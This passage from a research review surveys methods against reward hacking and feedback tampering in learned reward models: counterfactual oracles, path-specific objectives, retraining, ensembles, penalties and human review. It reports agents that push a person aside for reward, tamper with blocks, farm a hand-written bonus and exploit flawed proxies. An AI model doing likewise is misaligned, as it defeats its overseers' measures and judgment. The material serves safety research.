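Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, a prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in erasures but not when people read the predictions. A network trained on predictions that people read could have settled on 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.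 That prediction would be accurate only because people reading it raised the profit from 6 to 10.5.

The method requires a judge that the system can't manipulate and an outcome that the judge can measure. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, for example, people must test the treatment whenever the answer is erased. If a learned reward model is the judge, the system still has no reason to manipulate its readers, but it has a reason to write answers that the model overrates. Rare erasures also make learning slow. If 1% of answers are erased, the system needs about 100 questions for each training example.

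*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. People could then read every answer, but the system would have to predict what would happen if an answer went unread.

### Removing one path from action to reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows that several of these methods share a structure. It calls part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Examples are people's preferences and the physical implementation of a reward function. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on reward except those that pass through the delicate part.

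To calculate this, the agent replaces the delicate part's predicted future with a value that its action can't affect. The choice of replacement produces different methods:

- **The present value** gives a frozen reward model or current-reward optimization.
- **The value under a trusted policy** gives counterfactual reward. Decoupled approval is similar, but takes a separate sample from the agent's own policy.
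- **A forecast of how the delicate part usually changes** is a rougher option for designers who can't simulate a trusted policy.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent that evaluates its plans as if the person will stay where they are expects no reward from the short route, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, this second agent takes the short route, because it didn't cause the change in order to benefit from it.

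Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. With users' preferences as the delicate part, all three replacements slowed the drift in those preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

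Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the agent's unintended effects are also harmless. The researchers who call this property stability know of no general way to prove it. With a retrained reward model, people's judgments may change simply because they see the agent's output every day. The next version of the model would learn the changed judgments, even though the agent never tried to change them.

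Experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Designers can calculate them in a simulator or by making further assumptions about how the world works. To apply this to human feedback, they would need a simulated user, which would usually be another learned model.

### What repeated retraining achieves

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much retraining helps. As in the earlier gold-model experiments, a large reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, stood in for people. The proxies had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected comparisons of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it.

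In the first round, the average gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence with every method of combining the comparisons, as long as the policy restarted from the original model each round. Training each proxy on all the comparisons so far worked best, probably in part because this used more data than the 1,000 comparisons the first proxy had. But proxies trained on just the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse, so recent data helped even when the amount stayed the same.

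The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Retraining the reward model did not repair a policy that had already learned to exploit an earlier version. A planner that makes a new plan with each updated reward model would not carry over such habits, but it could not undo the effects of its earlier plans.

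These results show the benefit of retraining but do not test its main risk, because the gold model was a fixed network and the policy could not influence its future judgments. An experiment on feedback tampering would need judges whose opinions change in response to what the policy does.

Collecting new human comparisons every round is expensive, so some recent methods update the reward model without them. Huang and colleagues give the reward model access to the policy's internal states and update its final scoring layers after every training step. For each prompt, the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest become the new preferred and rejected pair. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 5.2% to 8.0% over the same training method with an ordinary reward model. The gain was 2.9% to 6.1% after correcting for length, and 6.3% on a summarization task.

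These gains suggest that updating a reward model as the policy changes is useful even without new labels. But if the reward model gives its highest score to an exploit, the next update will label the exploit as preferred and reinforce the mistake. The reward model's score also depends on the policy's internal states, so training has another way to raise the reward without improving the response.

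Wang and colleagues report that purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator. They cite experiments with a system called URPO as evidence that external human preference data is still necessary.

*CoRe* refits its reward model on the video generator's current samples throughout training, so that the feedback covers new kinds of samples as the generator changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead keeps a preference reward model as the main source of reward and adds penalties as problems appear. A separate language model looks for signs of reward hacking, especially in the responses that training is reinforcing, and describes each pattern it finds. A judge then checks new responses for those patterns, and each updated list of penalties applies from the next batch.

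People can inspect a written penalty more easily than a change to a network's weights, so they could notice if the list of penalties began to favour the policy. But the language model can describe a pattern only after it has appeared in the policy's responses. During training, this delay may result in a few batches of bad text. If a planning agent's first exploit does irreversible harm, however, the penalty would come too late, as would retraining.

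## What makes a reward model's answers safer to rely on?

A planning agent needs scores for every state its plans could reach, and those scores must rank the plans correctly. Developers can improve coverage by asking people about hypothetical behaviour before the agent acts. They can also spot unreliable scores by seeing where several models disagree, penalize unfamiliar behaviour, or have people check the most important plans. Retraining the model as the agent changes also helps with coverage, although Huang and colleagues consider full retraining at every iteration too expensive.

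### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It works as follows:

1. Train a generative model on recorded behaviour, so that it can produce starting states and predict what follows each action.
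2. Search this model for hypothetical sequences of behaviour that would be informative to ask about.
3. Ask the user to label them, and train the reward model on the labels.
4. Repeat until the reward model is good enough, and only then let the agent act.

The search looks for sequences that the reward model scores very high or very low, sequences on which several copies of the model disagree, and sequences unlike anything the user has labelled. A high-scoring sequence is useful because it may be one the agent would exploit. The search also has to balance novelty against realism. Giving realism no weight may produce sequences that could never happen, while giving it too much mostly reproduces the recorded behaviour.

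Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple 2D navigation task and a 2D car-racing game. The reward model learned to detect unsafe states before the agent acted. Its advantage over earlier methods was in situations unlike its training data, which are the situations a planner queries it about. However, the labels came from a program rather than people, so they contained no human mistakes.

### Human raters and a tampering test

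Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the method with people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent sees a 3D arena through a camera and should eat three apples, one of which is behind a gate. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. Labelling took only 10 more hours, with contractors watching short predicted videos and drawing curves to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

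The first 500 curves were for videos of random actions. For the other 200, Rahtz and colleagues adjusted the actions to make the reward model's predicted score as high or as low as possible. This adds training data where an agent that trusted the model would go, which may improve coverage more than another 200 random videos would.

The agent then planned with both models. It predicted the results of 128 random action sequences, each 100 steps long, and scored every predicted image with the reward model. It followed the best sequence for 50 steps, then planned again. Rahtz and colleagues present this as a method for safe exploration, but it is also close to current-reward optimization with a learned reward model.

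In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and all of them were mistakes by the contractors exploring the arena. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three.

Another version tested tampering. As in REALab, the distance between two blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could and barely did the task. The ReQueST agent was the only one that could do the task, although it sometimes touched the blocks in the smaller arenas. It had no incentive to move them, because its score came from predicted images rather than the distance between the blocks. Contractors had also given the lowest possible score whenever the agent came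 near a block, which required the designers to know about this form of tampering in advance.

The agent still gamed one part of its reward, a hand-written bonus. The reward model scored single images, so it could not detect that an apple had just been eaten. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which normally meant that the apple had disappeared. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away to make the predicted reward drop, and then turned back to do it again.

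Apples also appeared and disappeared in the predicted images, which made the videos harder to judge and the scores unstable. The reward model's error on held-out labels was a poor guide to the agent's performance, so the researchers chose the model's settings by running the agent in the actual arena. A designer who cannot risk a trial run could not do this.

### Combining several models

Even a well-trained reward model will score some states unreliably. An ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same input, may reveal some of these cases because their scores differ. The system can then use a pessimistic score, such as the lowest one or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

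Suppose three reward models score four plans. The spread here is the standard deviation of the three scores.

| Plan | Intended reward | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | −2 | −2, −2, 8 | 1.3 | −2 | −3.4 |
| Bad, overrated by all three | −2 | 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Unfamiliar but good | 3 | 0, 3, 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

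Between the familiar plan and the bad plan that a single model overrates, the mean selects the bad one and both pessimistic scores select the familiar one. But the pessimistic scores also reject the unfamiliar plan that is actually worth 3, and no way of combining the scores helps when all three models make the same mistake.

The models' scores must also be on the same scale. Human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one model might add 10 to every score. That model would then no longer affect the minimum. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

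In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in a version of the gold-model experiments. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and compared the mean of their scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among people.

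With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, neither pessimistic score led to overoptimization. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Optimizing the mean did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance.

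### When the models share a mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, but when one ranked a response highest, the others often disagreed. For two of the tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

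Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more errors than models from different runs. They tended to overrate the same responses, and using larger models did not remove this effect. Ensembles built from different pretraining runs were therefore more robust than those that varied only the fine-tuning, though both did better than single models. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, which takes much less compute.

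Even in the more diverse ensembles, the models shared some errors. Policies trained for factuality wrote summaries that were too short, while policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every model in an ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. Different pretraining seeds could not fix this, because all the models had learned from the same human comparisons. The gold-model experiments may understate the problem, because their wrong labels were flipped at random and did not consistently favour a feature such as length.

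A planner also searches for the plans on which an ensemble fails. If each of three models has an independent 1% chance of badly overrating a plan, all three will overrate about one plan in a million, or about ten in 10 million. If the models' errors usually have the same cause, that ten could approach 100,000.

Results on how to combine the scores are mixed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum worked worse than the alternatives they tried, while *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) recommends it. That paper also reduces the computation an ensemble needs by giving the models a shared network and separate final layers. Scoring 1,000 states one after another at 0.015 seconds per query would take 75 seconds with five full models, compared with 15 seconds with one.

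Designs that need less compute may lose some of the diversity that makes an ensemble useful. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier researchers found that ensembles were more effective against reward hacking when each member had its own small set of weights added throughout the network, rather than only its own final layer. Other researchers average the weights of several reward models into one model, which is more reliable on unfamiliar data and needs only one query. But the averaged model produces no disagreement for the agent to use as a warning. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) instead looks for a measure of uncertainty that developers can add to a reward model they have already trained.

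Whatever the method, a planner needs calibrated uncertainty. If a model gives 90% ranges for its scores, the intended reward should fall within them 90% of the time. Disagreement in an ensemble does not guarantee this. In the table, the plan that all three models overrate has a spread of less than 0.1 but an error of 8. *Features as Rewards* reported good calibration for detecting hallucinations, a narrow task whose answers people can check. To calibrate scores for hypothetical states, developers would need reliable labels for those states, which they lack.

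### Penalizing unfamiliar behaviour

A designer can also leave the scores unchanged and limit how far the agent acts on them. The usual KL penalty does this by keeping the policy near its starting point, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it does not correct the reward model's errors. It also offers less protection if the training comparisons came from another policy, because the starting policy's outputs may then differ from the reward model's training data too.

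Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem and diabetes simulation indicated that, for an agent that acts over many steps, a penalty on the states it visits suits the problem better than a penalty on its action probabilities. But both penalties depend on how unusual a plan is, not whether it is good.

Suppose a base policy follows a familiar plan half the time and an unfamiliar plan one time in a million. The plans are equally good, but the reward model overrates the unfamiliar one by 8. Always following the familiar plan gives a KL divergence from the base policy of ln 2, or 0.7, and always following the unfamiliar one gives ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. If the KL penalty's weight β is 0.1, the penalty is only 1.3 larger for the unfamiliar plan, so the agent still chooses it. A β above about 0.6 would prevent this, but it would also rule out an equally unusual plan that really was better by 7.

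A penalty on visited states can be even stricter. If the unfamiliar plan's states occur in no other plan, the χ² term in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is about a million. With a correlation of 0.8 between the learned and true rewards, the bound then guarantees an improvement in true reward only if the learned reward rises by more than 600 standard deviations.

Query access is meant to let a planning agent judge unfamiliar plans without trying them, but a penalty strong enough to make the scores trustworthy excludes most of those plans. The remaining plans are useful if the designer wants somewhat better versions of known behaviour.

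### Choosing a policy for a range of possible rewards

In distributionally robust methods, the designer sets an error budget δ and considers every reward function within that distance of the learned one. The standard version selects the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Wang and colleagues, who derived the worst-case regret for a single prompt, instead select the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

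The two objectives can give quite different answers. Suppose two responses score 0.9 and 0.7, and the errors in the two scores add up to at most 0.5. If the policy returns the first response with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, its worst-case reward is

0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) − 0.5p = 0.7 − 0.3p,

because the worst error takes the whole 0.5 from the response the policy uses most. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the standard method chooses between the responses at random and ignores their scores.

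Regret compares the policy with the best choice under the same reward function. If the policy always returns the first response, its worst-case regret is 0.3, since the second response might really be worth 1.2. Choosing between the two with equal probability has a worst-case regret of 0.35. Returning the first response 70% of the time gives the lowest worst-case regret, 0.21, so the regret method still uses the ranking. With a budget of 0.2 or less, it always returns the first response. As the budget grows beyond that, the probability of returning each response approaches 50%.

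Wang and colleagues turned this into a training method by adding a bonus to the reward. Their method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two common reinforcement learning algorithms without the bonus. The standard robust method reached only 0.79, so preparing for the worst case can work less well than ignoring the reward model's errors.

These scores come from another reward model. The theory covers single responses to a prompt and requires the designer to choose the error budget. If a model overrates an unfamiliar state by more than the budget allows, the worst-case calculation leaves out the real situation. A random choice between plans may be unacceptable if one of them could do irreversible harm.

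### Having people check the decisive plans

People can correct errors that a whole ensemble shares, but only for a small number of plans. In the 3D experiment, a contractor labelled 700 clips of 50 steps each in 10 hours, or a little under a minute per clip. At that rate, a 100-step plan would take just under two minutes to judge. The agent replans 18 times in a 900-step episode and compares 128 plans each time.

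| Plans that people judge | Time each time the agent replans | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 4.3 hours | 77 hours |
| The five with the highest scores | 10 minutes | 3 hours |
| Only the one with the highest score | 2 minutes | 36 minutes |

Checking the top five plans takes about 4% as long as checking all of them. Most of the other labels would not affect the decision, because the agent was not going to choose those plans. But even two minutes per decision is too slow for routine use, since an episode lasts only about 15 seconds. Designers could reserve such checks for plans that are hard to reverse, or do most of them before deployment, as ReQueST does when it collects labels for the sequences with the highest predicted reward.

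High scores and disagreement between models identify different problems. In the table of four plans, the models barely disagree about the plan that all three overrate, but it has the highest score, so a person checking the top-scoring plans would see it. The unfamiliar good plan has the second-lowest minimum score, so a pessimistic agent would discard it. But the models disagree about whether it is better than the familiar plan, and one accurate label would settle that.

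Having people check only the top few plans works less well as the search gets larger. Suppose the reward model overrates one plan in 10,000 by enough to place it above every sound plan. A planner that compares 128 plans will rarely encounter an overrated one, but a planner that compares 10 million will have about 1,000 of them at the top of its list, so people could reject hundreds of plans without reaching a sound one. Adding each rejection to the reward model's training data should lower the scores of similar plans, but that depends on how the network generalizes.

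People can also approve bad plans. If an agent keeps proposing plans until one passes, it selects for plans whose faults people miss, much as best-of-n selects for a reward model's errors. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognize unsafe states, or at least the states around them. They consider this assumption reasonable for current tasks but possibly too strong for future systems, which may tamper in ways people cannot recognize. Human labels would then need to be supported by scalable oversight, methods that help people judge work they could not evaluate on their own.
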